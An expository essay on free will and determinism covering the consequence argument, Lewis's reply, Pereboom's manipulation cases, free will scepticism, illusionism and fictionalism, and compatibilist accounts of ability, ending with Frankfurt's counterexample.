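# Free will as a useful fiction, and whether it is compatible with determinism and superdeterminism

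## Determinism, free will and the senses of "useful fiction"

Free will is the kind of control over one's actions that makes a choice "up to" the person making it. Philosophers have argued about it for roughly two thousand years, and much of the argument concerns determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails its state at every other time. The Stoics accepted that earlier causes fix every human choice, but denied that this stops our actions from being up to us. Chrysippus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), held that an action is up to you when it comes about through your own choice among the options you see, rather than through outside compulsion. Alexander of Aphrodisias disagreed, holding that a person who acts freely can still do the thing or leave it undone, whatever her character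 and circumstances.

Some people who doubt that free will exists call it a useful fiction, but they do not all mean the same thing by this. They disagree even about whether the sentence "I could have done otherwise" is true.

### What determinism is

Carl Hoefer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, starts from a world that has a well-defined state at each time and laws of nature that hold everywhere and always. If the state at one time and the laws together logically entail the states at all other times, the world is deterministic. Christian List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, gives a formal version. Let a history *h* assign a state to every moment, let *h*ₜ be the part of that history up to time *t*, and let Ω be the set of all histories that the laws allow. Then determinism is the claim that

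for any *h* and *h*′ in Ω and any time *t*, if *h*ₜ = *h*′ₜ, then *h* = *h*′.

Determinism means that lawful histories that agree up to some moment never diverge afterwards. If any such histories do diverge, the laws are indeterministic. List's definition holds the whole past fixed, while Hoefer's holds fixed a single moment, but this makes little difference to the question of free will because determinism in either sense leaves only one possible future.

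Under determinism, the state that entails later events has to be the state of the whole world. Hoefer imagines Mary, who notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier the starlight had not yet entered the solar system, so no description of the solar system at that time could have entailed her decision. In many physical theories the present also entails the past. This troubles hardly anyone, because we think of the past as settled and beyond our control, and we worry that something beyond our control settles what we do.

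Determinism is an empirical claim, and nobody knows whether it is true. Most interpretations of quantum mechanics are indeterministic, but some are deterministic, and physicists still disagree about proposals such as superdeterminism, which would explain quantum correlations by hidden properties of particles. Whether determinism is strictly true may also matter less to the free will debate than it seems. Hoefer points out that if a stray particle appeared once every thousand years and nature were otherwise deterministic, determinism would be false, but our worries about freedom would not change.

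### Prediction, fate and causes

In the early nineteenth century, Pierre Laplace illustrated determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and every position and could calculate the whole future from them. Determinism is different from predictability, although this image has led many people to equate the two. Even if the laws are deterministic, no intelligence inside a world like ours could do the calculation, and in chaotic systems a tiny error in the starting data ruins even a modest forecast. Predictability doesn't require determinism either, since a casino can predict its yearly takings rather well whether or not each spin of the wheel is a matter of chance.

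Fatalism is the idea that an outcome will happen whatever one does. Saul Smilansky's *The Reality of Free Will* (2024) describes a person choosing between schnitzel and spaghetti for lunch, and the same example shows how fatalism differs from determinism. If she is fated to have schnitzel, she will get it even if she orders spaghetti. If determinism is true, she gets schnitzel because she orders it, and she orders it because she thought it over and preferred it. She would have got spaghetti if she had ordered it. Her thinking is part of how the past produces the result, so determinism gives her no reason to stop deliberating and wait to see what comes.

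Determinism also doesn't follow from the claim that everything has a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism lists "every event has a cause" and "if an event is caused, then it is causally determined" as separate premises. One can accept the first without the second, because a cause may make its effect likely without guaranteeing it. Most everyday causes are like this. In another of Hoefer's examples, the start of a football game sends Ted to the fridge for a beer, unless the phone rings with bad news, an asteroid is about to hit the house, or Ted decides against it. Causes such as his thirst or the game being on look more like Ted's reasons than like a threat to his freedom. A much more disturbing claim is that the state of the world in 1900, plus the laws of nature, entails that Ted gets the beer.

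### Three things called free will

Back to lunch. The diner has ordered schnitzel. Was she free? That depends on which of three things one is asking about.

One is the ability to do otherwise, which philosophers also call leeway. In a conditional sense, she could have ordered spaghetti, because she would have ordered it if she had preferred it. In the "all-in" sense, she could have ordered it only if that was possible with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed, including her preferences. Under determinism, it was not. Smilansky observes that people on opposite sides of the debate usually agree on both conclusions and disagree about which sense of "could" matters.

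The conditional sense of "could" seems too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Luke, an agoraphobic who cannot bring himself to choose to go outside. It may be true that Luke would go out if he chose to, yet nobody would say that he is able to. So a defender of free will in a deterministic world needs a sense of "could" in which Luke could not go out but the diner could order spaghetti.

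Whether she was the source of what she did is a different question. Suppose the kitchen had run out of spaghetti and nobody had told her. She could not have eaten spaghetti, but eating schnitzel was still her own doing, since she wanted it, considered it and asked for it. The traditional example is Martin Luther's "here I stand; I can do no other", which took full responsibility for his stand while apparently denying that he had an alternative. (List reads the remark more mildly, as meaning that Luther could have done otherwise only by sacrificing his integrity.) A person can also have alternatives without fully being the source of her action. Smilansky's example is a diner who hears that there are excellent reasons to avoid the schnitzel today but insists on it anyway, so that we begin to suspect a compulsion.

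Philosophers often conflate these two ideas, as do people in ordinary speech. *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* quotes a passage from the philosopher Robert Kane in which "up to us" suggests both that we could have acted otherwise and that our actions begin with us.

Basic desert requires a different kind of control. Suppose the diner takes the last schnitzel, knowing it was promised to a colleague who is running late. Scolding her may make her behave better next time, but basic desert sets such benefits aside. In the philosopher Derk Pereboom's definition, an agent deserves blame in the basic sense just because she performed the action, understanding its moral status. Someone could consistently grant that the diner acted on her own wants, and that she would have left the schnitzel alone had she cared more about her colleague, but deny that she deserves blame in this sense,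 on the ground that nobody ultimately chooses how much she cares about her colleagues. An argument that establishes free will as the source of action may therefore leave open whether anyone deserves blame in the basic sense.

### Why chance does not help

Even if determinism threatens freedom, indeterminism may not restore it, because an undetermined choice looks like a random one.

Suppose the diner's choice is undetermined. Then there are two possible histories that are identical up to the moment she orders. She has the same hunger, the same memory of last week's schnitzel and the same thoughts in both, but she orders schnitzel in one and spaghetti in the other. Nothing about her before that moment explains the difference. She has alternatives in the all-in sense, but which of them becomes real seems to be luck. *Choose Your Illusion*, an essay on self-deception about free will, calls such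 choices "arbitrary, nay lucky".

*Only what exists can cause* (2022) traces this old objection through Cicero, Gassendi, Hume and Roderick Chisholm. Peter van Inwagen named it the *Mind* argument because it had appeared so often in the journal *Mind*. Quantum physics does not remove it. Suppose the laws give the diner a ninety per cent chance of ordering schnitzel, and this figure reflects her tastes. The laws and the past then fix the probabilities instead of the outcome, and she has no more say over those probabilities than she had over the outcome under determinism.

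The objection shows that indeterminism is not enough for free will, but leaves open whether free will needs it. Libertarians (the name is unrelated to the political doctrine) think that it does. They know the problem well and add something to chance. Some hold, for instance, that the person herself, and not merely her beliefs and desires, causes the choice. Much of the dispute about their view is over whether that addition makes sense.

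### Four meanings of "useful fiction"

**A higher-level description that is true.** Someone who calls free will a useful fiction may only mean that fundamental physics does not use the term. "Fiction" is then the wrong word, because fundamental physics does not use "belief" or "intention" either, and few people conclude that nobody believes anything. List builds a defence of free will on this comparison. A psychological description of the diner mentions her tastes, her beliefs and the menu, and a vast number of particle arrangements would fit it equally well. Each arrangement leads to only one order, but some may lead to schnitzel and others to spaghetti. If so, her psychological state up to noon is consistent with both orders, although her exact physical state is not. In List's view, "I could have done otherwise" is then true, because we should use our best theory of agents, not particle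 physics, to determine what an agent can do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the general point that whether a system counts as deterministic can depend on the level at which one describes it.

**A false belief worth keeping.** This is Smilansky's illusionism. He grants that people have a real but limited kind of control, such as the diner's control over her lunch. But he thinks that most people also believe in something stronger, libertarian free will, that it does not exist, and that society would be worse off if they found out. *Folk intuitions, slippery slopes, and necessary fictions* (2007) splits illusionism into a descriptive claim about what most people believe and a normative claim that one should not dispel the belief. On this view, "I could have done otherwise", in the all-in sense, is false, and it is useful only as long as people believe it.

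In one sense, a useful fiction is a pretence that nobody need believe. The philosopher Hans Vaihinger made "useful fiction" a technical term in *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911). The economist John Weymark summarises Vaihinger's fictions as idealisations that people adopt although they know them to be untrue. Modern fictionalists apply the idea to numbers and morality, among other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) reports that some of them think the speaker only pretends to assert something, while others think she asserts something other than what her words literally mean. On either account, the diner who says "I could have done otherwise" does not literally assert it, and if asked whether she meant it as metaphysics, she would say no.

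The philosopher William Irwin takes this view of free will. In an essay quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Moral, religious and free-will fictionalism* (2015), Irwin says he still feels "that I could have chosen steak", and concludes, "I cannot believe in free will, but I can accept it." The blogger, who also rejects free will, objects that acting as though we had free will is not the same as accepting that it exists. Irwin also suspects that this acceptance is involuntary, which is odd because people can normally stop pretending.

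**An assumption in a decision-maker's self-model.** A self-model is an agent's representation of itself within its picture of the world. To choose, the diner has to treat schnitzel and spaghetti as things she might order and work out what each would be like. She doesn't yet know which she will order, and finding out takes time. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) uses a formal model of a conscious machine to explain the feeling of freedom along these lines. The explanation works equally well whether the machine is deterministic or probabilistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes mathematical agents that count themselves as part of the universe they predict, and that choose by comparing the expected results of their possible actions.

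Whether "I could have done otherwise" is true on this meaning depends on how one takes "could". It is true if it means that nothing the diner knew before choosing ruled out the spaghetti. If it means that the past and the laws left the spaghetti open, it is false under determinism. She need not assert either while she is deciding. This kind of openness consists in her not knowing what she will choose, so it would end if she found out beforehand. List's kind would survive that discovery, because it depends on how psychological descriptions relate to physical ones.

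### The main positions

The table lists the usual forms of five positions that recur in the literature. Here "free will" means the control needed for basic desert, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Position | Can free will exist in a deterministic world? | Do people have it? | "I could have done otherwise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Yes | Usually yes | True in the sense that matters, or not needed for free will |
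| Libertarianism | No | Yes, because some choices are undetermined | True, even with the whole past held fixed |
| Free will scepticism | Usually no, and most sceptics add that chance would not help | No | False in any sense that would support basic desert |
| Illusionism | Not the libertarian kind | Not the libertarian kind; Smilansky allows a limited compatibilist kind | False in the all-in sense, but people should go on believing it |
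| Fictionalism | Usually no | No | Worth saying and acting on, without believing it |

Unlike compatibilism, the positions in the last two rows can be combined with scepticism. An illusionist and a sceptic can agree that libertarian free will does not exist and disagree only about whether to tell people. A fictionalist can agree with both that it does not exist and still use the language of free will. Compatibilists and sceptics seldom disagree about how the diner came to order the schnitzel. Smilansky compares them to people who set a bar at different heights, with the compatibilist's low enough for most adults to clear on most days and the sceptic's too high for anyone to clear.

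## The case that determinism leaves no free will

Under determinism, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix what the diner orders. She has no control over either, so it seems she has no control over her order. Peter van Inwagen developed this reasoning into the consequence argument, which he set out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) and has continued to revise. He uses "free will" to mean the ability to do otherwise.

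Van Inwagen's argument relies on the past and the laws of nature, and people do seem powerless over both. It is easy to confuse with the fatalist's much worse argument, which is that if it is already true that the diner will order schnitzel, then she must order it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* gives the usual reply, that a statement can be true without being necessary. A forecast of her lunch could be true simply because she will freely choose schnitzel.

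### The consequence argument step by step

Van Inwagen's definitions, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, start with an operator written N. "N*p*" means that *p* is true and that nobody has, or ever had, a choice about whether *p* is true. That the dinosaurs died out is an example. He then needs two rules of inference, in which □ means "necessarily" and ⊃ means "if … then":

- Alpha: from □*p*, infer N*p*.
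- Beta: from N*p* and N(*p* ⊃ *q*), infer N*q*.

Alpha is hard to dispute, since nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. Beta sounds nearly as safe. Suppose a volcano will erupt tonight and nobody has a choice about that. Suppose also that nobody has a choice about whether lava will cover the island if the volcano erupts. Then surely nobody has a choice about whether lava will cover the island.

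Let P₀ describe the complete state of the world at some time before anyone had a choice about anything. Let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth you like, such as that the diner orders schnitzel. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* gives the standard version in seven steps:

1. □((P₀ & L) ⊃ P). This follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)). This is step 1 rearranged.
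3. N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. NP₀. Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L ⊃ P), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

Since P could be any truth, nobody has ever had a choice about anything. The conclusion applies to the diner however thoughtful and free from compulsion she is. A compatibilist who wants to keep the ability to do otherwise has to reject step 4, step 6 or one of the two rules.

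### The coin that Sally did not toss

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample showing that Beta is invalid, at least as van Inwagen first understood the operator N. Suppose Sally could have tossed a fair coin but didn't. The coin did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. But Sally did have a choice about whether the coin landed *neither* heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it.

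A short derivation shows why this is a problem for Beta. Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads" and *q* be "the coin does not land tails". It is a truth of logic that *p* ⊃ (*q* ⊃ (*p* & *q*)), so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Applying Beta with N*p* and then with N*q* gives N(*p* & *q*), which is false. Hardly anyone wants to give up Alpha, so Beta must be rejected.

Van Inwagen repaired the argument by changing what N means. Originally, Sally had a choice about *p* only if she could do something that *would* have made *p* false. Now it is enough that she could do something such that, if she had done it, *p* *might* have been false. If she had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so she did have a choice about *p* and the counterexample fails. The premises about the past and the laws look about as plausible as before, since there is nothing the diner can do such that,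 if she did it, the dinosaurs might have survived.

Philosophers still argue about whether Beta is now safe. Hausmann, in *The consequence argument ungrounded*, argues that on the revised reading of N that van Inwagen proposed in 2008 and 2015, either Beta entails fatalism or a new counterexample defeats it. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) defends even the old rule, if one accepts Robert Stalnaker's theory of "if" sentences. On that theory, either the coin would have landed heads if Sally had tossed it, or it would have landed tails. We can't know which, but in either case she was able to do something that would have made *p* or *q* false, so N*p* and N*q* are not both true.

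The dispute may matter less than it used to, because the argument can now be made without Beta. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) calls a possible world (a complete way things could be) a "might-world" if someone is able to do something such that, if they did it, that world might be the actual one. He assumes that every might-world has the same laws as the actual world and shares at least one momentary state with it. But if determinism is true, no world other than the actual one meets both conditions. The actual world is then the only might-world, and nobody is able to do anything except what they actually do.

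The logic is simple, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the two assumptions. In that paper van Inwagen defends only the assumption about the past, drawing on a remark by the philosopher Carl Ginet: "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past."

### Lewis's reply

In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), David Lewis answered an early version of the argument, which concerns a judge, J, who does not raise his hand. *van Inwagen on Free Will* gives its last premise as "J could not have rendered L false." Lewis thought this premise fails to distinguish two abilities.

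If the diner, who orders schnitzel at noon in a deterministic world, had ordered spaghetti instead, either the whole past would have been different or something would have happened contrary to the actual laws of nature. Lewis prefers the second answer. On his view, the past would have been the same until a moment before noon, when some tiny event in her brain would have broken those laws and caused her to order spaghetti. Her order would not have caused that event, and the order itself would not have broken any law.

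So a compatibilist has to say that she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, some event would have broken a law. Lewis accepts this, but he denies that she was able to do something that would itself have broken a law or caused an event that did. That would be an extraordinary power, like being able to throw a stone faster than light, and compatibilism does not imply that anyone has it.

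If Lewis's weaker ability is enough for having a choice about the laws, step 6 is false, but that doesn't mean anyone can break the laws. If having a choice requires the stronger ability, step 6 is true, but Beta fails at step 7. The diner can't break the laws, and she can't bring it about that the laws hold *and* she orders spaghetti, but it doesn't follow that she can't order spaghetti.

Graham (2017), in *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of van Inwagen's collected essays, thinks this reply is decisive, and supports it with an example that does not mention determinism. Alice sits in front of a button that she has no desire to press, and she doesn't press it. She says that she was of course able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to, since otherwise she would have had no reason to press it. Then Alice was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the very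 recent past would have been slightly different, because it would have contained a desire that it in fact lacked. Nobody would conclude from this that Alice can change the past, and Graham thinks that, in the same way, being able to act otherwise under determinism does not imply being able to change the laws of nature.

### What an incompatibilist can answer

Van Inwagen would answer Graham that Alice was *not* able to press the button, given that she had no desire to. This is consistent but hard to accept, and Graham reasonably says that abilities don't seem to vanish whenever we lack a wish to use them. A more plausible answer is to accept what Graham says about Alice but reject the comparison. A slightly different desire could have come about naturally, at least if the world is indeterministic, whereas no past could have led naturally to an event contrary to the laws.

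The main answer, though, is that even Lewis's weaker ability is too much to claim. Van Inwagen imagines being far from Jerusalem and claiming that he is able to be there in thirty seconds. No law of nature forbids his being in Jerusalem at that time, since he could have set out yesterday, but given where he is now, he would be claiming the power to work miracles. In a second example, it is five o'clock and Tim is about to go to a reception. The past and the laws already entail that he will have a third martini at 7:07. Someone who believes both in determinism and in Tim's ability to stop at two must say that Tim can do something that he will not do unless a causally impossible event happens first. Van Inwagen thinks that this is also a power to work miracles.

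Van Inwagen adds a case about promising. Suppose you accept determinism and believe in free will, and you have somehow learned that next week you will answer "Yes" to an important question. A friend whose life depends on your answer begs you to promise to say "No". You would refuse because you couldn't keep the promise. But on your own view you *are* able to say "No", so why not promise? Van Inwagen is not sure what the best reply is. One possible reply is that an honest promise requires expecting to do the thing, as well as being able to. Someone who has slept through every alarm for a year may be able to get up at five tomorrow and still be right not to promise to, because he expects not to do it. If that is correct, the case shows something about honest promising but little about what people are able to do.

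Van Inwagen also says the compatibilist's best response to the charge of miracle-working is to accept it and argue that it does no harm. Suppose the past and the laws entail that a certain window pane will never break. It would still break if someone threw a brick at it, and the past and the laws would then not have ruled out its breaking. We can likewise say that Tim was able to stop at two martinis instead of drinking a third, although, given determinism, he was never going to use that ability.

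Van Inwagen doesn't think anyone can refute either side, and describes himself as "counting costs". *No Easy Compatibilism* takes a similar view of the traditional replies, since a compatibilist has to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and either denial has a theoretical drawback. Lewis's reply has a further problem. Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, agrees with him that acting freely in a deterministic world doesn't require the ability to perform miracles, but argues that his view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we have that ability. She thinks he needs an account of abilities in terms of what people would do under various conditions. Lewis had no such account in 1981, but an outline of one was found among his papers after his death. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain its basic idea in *Nihil Obstat*, which is that a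 person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to her doing it.

Lewis's reply shows that a compatibilist can consistently reject the consequence argument, so the argument falls short of a proof. But the reply doesn't seem decisive either, because Lewis assumes that the diner could have ordered spaghetti, and whether she really could depends on what abilities are.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

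Even if she could have ordered spaghetti, in whatever sense the compatibilist prefers, that may not settle whether people deserve blame. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, holds that a person is responsible for what she has done only if there was *some* occasion on which she could have acted otherwise, which leaves open what else responsibility requires. Derk Pereboom thinks the source of the action is what matters. He is concerned with the control needed for basic desert, and his main argument against compatibilism consists of four stories about a man called Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. Gregg Caruso (2014), also a free will sceptic, presents all four.

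In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by a kind of radio. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing this will guarantee that he decides to kill White. He would not have decided to do so if they hadn't pressed it. Yet Plum satisfies the conditions that compatibilists usually propose. He endorses his desire to kill White, his selfishness is in character, he is not driven by an irresistible urge, and he would have decided differently had his reasons been different in certain ways. Pereboom expects most people to say that Plum is not responsible.

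In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason in a way that leads, decades later, to the same decision. It would be odd if the delay made him responsible. In Case 3, Plum's community, rather than neuroscientists, trained him to be egoistic before he was old enough to resist or change the training. In Case 4, he grows up in normal circumstances in a deterministic universe, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to kill White through the same reasoning. Pereboom finds no difference between one case and the next that would justify a different verdict. He argues that the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in Case 1 is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision, which is equally true in Case 4.

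De Marco and Cyr divide the replies into soft-line and hard-line in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. A soft-liner says Plum is not responsible in some of the manipulation cases and looks for the feature that excuses him. A hard-liner says that he is responsible even when the neuroscientists manipulate him, or at least that we have no good reason to deny it.

John Martin Fischer takes the soft line on Case 1. He argues that an agent must have made his way of reasoning his own, and a man whose reasoning someone altered a second ago hasn't. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, answers that sudden outside influences are ordinary. People behave worse after bad news and judge others more harshly when there is a bad smell in the room, yet we don't usually deny that the resulting decisions are theirs. Eddy Nahmias suggested another difference,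 which is that we may imagine the neuroscientists would have turned up the dial if Plum had been kinder. Pereboom responds by limiting the equipment to exactly fifteen "egoistic strength units", which is just enough today but would not have been enough if Plum had recently had a pay rise.

Whatever difference the soft-liner finds, someone can usually build a new case without it. If he objects that Plum's existing character was bypassed, Alfred Mele has a case in which there is no character to bypass. The goddess Diana creates a zygote in a deterministic world, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. If the soft-liner objects instead to another person's scheming, De Marco and Cyr describe a change that nobody planned, in which a freak electromagnetic storm rearranges the values of a gentle woman, Natalie, overnight. She wakes up, thinks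 it over and kills her neighbour.

That makes the hard line more attractive than it first sounds. Michael McKenna accepts that there is no relevant difference between the cases, but he reasons from Case 4 back to Case 1. He argues that it isn't clear at the outset that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 is not responsible, so it isn't clear in Case 1 either. McKenna also points to real people, such as new parents and religious converts, who sometimes report drastic changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled. Pereboom replies that someone who is undecided about Case 4 should still be open to new considerations, and that Case 1 may help her decide. But he admits that the argument is "not rationally coercive", meaning that a compatibilist who considers Case 1 and still holds Plum responsible is not being irrational.

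Our reactions to these cases may also not be reactions to determinism. De Marco and Cyr adapt another case from Mele, in which manipulators give a gentle woman, Paru, a killer's values overnight, but it is undetermined until the last moment whether she will kill one neighbour, kill the other or pass out. She still seems blameless. If so, determinism can't be the only thing that excuses manipulated people, and libertarians must also explain why she is blameless. This isn't much of a problem for a sceptic like Pereboom, who rejects libertarian accounts anyway, but it weakens the inference from Plum's innocence to the claim that determinism in particular excuses him.

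### Arguments that do not need determinism

Galen Strawson's argument against ultimate responsibility does not depend on whether determinism is true. You do what you do, in the circumstances you are in, because of the way you are. To be ultimately responsible for what you do, you would therefore have to be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in the mental respects that matter. That would require having chosen, for reasons, to be that way. But those reasons would have come from the way you already were, so you would have to be responsible for that too, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices about what to be like. Adding chance doesn't help, because you are no more responsible for a change in your character that happens by luck than for one that was inevitable.

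Most critics attack the second step. We usually hold a baker responsible for a loaf even though she isn't responsible for the existence of wheat, so they ask why responsibility for an action should require responsibility for everything it came from. Strawson can reply that character is not a raw material like wheat, because it determines what a person chooses. He also has in mind a very strong kind of responsibility, the kind that would make it fair to send someone to hell. One can agree with him that nobody has it and still hold that people have some weaker kind that matters. The regress alone doesn't settle whether a weaker kind is enough for basic desert.

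Many people have met the case against free will through neuroscience. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they liked, and to note the position of a moving spot on a clock when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began to build up roughly half a second before the movement, but the volunteers dated the urge to only about a fifth of a second before it. This looked as though the brain had decided before the person knew. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed instead that brain activity drifts up and down at random and people move when it crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings backwards from the movement would then give the appearance of a steady build-up, even if nobody had decided anything when it began. On either explanation, the experiments test whether a conscious intention starts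 the movement, not whether determinism is true. These are separate questions, because an unconscious cause may leave the outcome open, and decisions in a fully deterministic brain could still be conscious. The philosopher Marcelo Fischborn reports Nahmias's objection that determinism of the relevant kind requires a closed system, which a brain is not, and that even later studies such as Soon and colleagues (2008) do not show that earlier events made a decision inevitable.

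### What sceptics would give up and keep

Pereboom, Caruso and the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky (*Determined*, 2023) all conclude that nobody deserves blame or praise in the basic sense. This rules out retributive punishment, because a retributivist thinks that a wrongdoer should suffer just for having knowingly done wrong. It also rules out some of our ordinary moral talk. Pereboom thinks that if a man could not have refrained from abusing his wife, it would be unfair and mistaken to tell him that he ought to have refrained, in the sense of "ought" that makes a demand on him. One may still say that it would be better if he stopped, and recommend that he stop, as long as he may become able to and saying so may help.

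Sceptics think most of the rest survives. On Pereboom's account, people can still deliberate as long as they aren't certain what they will do and believe their deliberation will make a difference. They can also hold each other responsible in a forward-looking way. If a friend has treated you badly, Caruso explains, you can ask why she did it and whether she thinks it was right, in order to protect those she might hurt, repair the relationship and help her change. She is a suitable person to ask because she can respond to reasons. Compatibilists usually make the same ability a condition of *deserving* blame, so in everyday life the two sides would often treat her in much the same way.

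Pereboom recommends replacing resentment and indignation with disappointment, sorrow and concern, which he thinks work as well and provoke less resistance. He would still allow fury in emergencies, because we share it with bears and wolves and it involves no belief about desert. He admits that whether we would be better off living this way is an empirical question. He is optimistic, while Smilansky's illusionism depends on the prediction that we would be worse off.

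Sceptics might appeal to deterrence to justify punishing people who are really dangerous. The psychologist Joachim Krueger argues in *Free Will: Reality and Perception* (2026) that punishment makes sense only if choices have causes, since otherwise it could not change future behaviour. But a threat could make a crime less likely without determining whether anyone commits it. Pereboom agrees that deterrence is consistent with scepticism but objects to it on moral grounds. It might justify savage sentences if they worked, or framing an innocent person when the police can't find the culprit, and it uses some people for the benefit of others.

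Pereboom's alternative is modelled on quarantine. We confine carriers of a serious infectious disease, even though their illness isn't their fault, because we have a right to protect ourselves. The same right allows us to confine violent people whether or not they deserve it, but only with the minimum harm that safety requires. We would have to try to rehabilitate people in detention, just as we try to cure people in quarantine. For some minor offences, nothing more than monitoring would be justified. Pereboom thinks this rules out the death penalty and the most common kinds of prison. Sceptics would also put more effort into education, jobs and mental health care, so that fewer people become dangerous.

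The most serious objection to this model is that it seems to justify locking up people who haven't done anything wrong. A carrier can be quarantined before infecting anyone, so if danger justifies detention, a dangerous person could be detained before committing a crime. A retributivist can answer that a person who has done no wrong deserves no punishment, but a sceptic can't, having given up the notion of desert. The same problem affects the length of detention. Someone who commits a modest assault and can't be rehabilitated might stay confined for life, while a murderer who is certain never to kill again could go free.

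Sceptics reply that the right of self-defence has limits. Confinement is a grave harm, and forecasts of violence are often wrong, so detaining people because of them would harm many who were never going to hurt anyone. Sceptics can add that a potential attacker, unlike a virus, can usually listen to reasons, so the state has to try warnings, treatment and supervision before it locks anybody up. This is a good reply for now, but part of it depends on forecasts being unreliable. If a test could identify future killers almost without error, and only confinement would stop them, a sceptic would have to say that we may confine them before they kill. Pereboom's comparison with disease suggests that he should accept this, provided we make their confinement as comfortable as safety allows.

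## The case that free will is real in a deterministic world

Some compatibilists hold that the diner was able to order spaghetti even if determinism is true. Others hold that she ordered schnitzel freely whether or not she was able to order anything else. The first group still needs an account of abilities, which Lewis's reply to the consequence argument did not provide. That account must not imply that Luke, the agoraphobic who cannot bring himself to choose to go outside, is able to go outside.

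### The conditional analysis

Compatibilists long took "could have done otherwise" to mean "would have done otherwise if some condition had held", usually that the person had chosen or tried to. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this conditional analysis to David Hume. On this analysis, the diner could have ordered spaghetti because she would have done so if, for example, she had chosen to. Such statements can be true under determinism, just as a window pane that never breaks would break if someone threw a brick at it.

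Luke is a counterexample because he would go out if he chose to, but he can't. *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* (Knowles 2025) gives a similar case in which hypnosis or a brain implant keeps someone from wanting to go for a walk. She would go if she wanted to, but she isn't free to want to.

List adapts an argument from the philosopher Keith Lehrer that shows the fault more clearly. Suppose Luke doesn't choose to go out, and he can't go out unless he chooses to. It follows that he can't go out, but not that he wouldn't go out if he chose to. So "he can" and "he would if he chose" don't mean the same thing.

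A defender of the analysis can apply it again, this time to the choice. Perhaps Luke was able to go out only if he was also able to *choose* to, and he was able to choose to only if he would have chosen to go had he judged it best. Luke fails this test, because he may judge it best to fetch his medicine and still be unable to choose to go. The diner passes, but we can then ask whether she was able to judge spaghetti best. If the answer requires another "if", the analysis never ends. It would be better to stop at some lasting feature of the person.

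### Abilities as dispositions

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara think abilities are like fragility. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it, because its fragility lies in how the glass is made. A glass can be fragile in a deterministic world without ever breaking, so a person there can presumably have abilities she never uses. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, calls these philosophers "dispositional compatibilists" and credits them with reviving the older project.

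Franklin's review of Vihvelin's book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, published under the same title, reports her view that we have free will because we have a bundle of dispositions and our surroundings don't obstruct them. One of these is a disposition to make choices on the basis of reasons. Smith likewise considers how someone would respond across a range of slightly different situations, rather than in just one. By this standard, Luke lacks the disposition because he stays in however many good reasons he is given to go outside. The diner has it, since she would change her order if she were told that the spaghetti is excellent today or that the schnitzel is burnt.

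Whittle objects that these philosophers have analysed the wrong ability. List illustrates the problem with a pianist who can generally play a certain Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the general, or "global", ability to play it, but she lacks the "local" ability to play it there and then. Local abilities seem to be what matters when we ask whether someone could have done otherwise on a particular occasion.

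Vihvelin can reply that free will also requires the absence of obstacles, and that panic is an obstacle. An incompatibilist will then ask why the past and the laws of nature aren't obstacles too. The natural answer is that an obstacle, in the ordinary sense of the word, is something that would get in your way if you tried. Panic would stop the pianist if she tried to play, whereas nothing in the past would have stopped the diner if she had asked for spaghetti. But this answer relies on another "if", and it won't persuade anyone who found the consequence argument convincing.

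### Frankfurt's idle device

In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility doesn't require being able to do otherwise. In a restaurant version of his example, the diner is about to take the last schnitzel, which she knows someone promised to a colleague. A man called Black wants her to take it, and has secretly put a device in her brain that will make her decide to take it if she shows any sign of deciding against it. She shows no such sign and takes the schnitzel out of greed, so the device does nothing.

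She could not have decided otherwise, yet she seems as blameworthy as she would have been without the device. Frankfurt concluded, in a principle Knowles quotes, that a lack of alternatives does not excuse people unless it is the *only* reason they acted as they did. The diner would have had that excuse if the device had fired.

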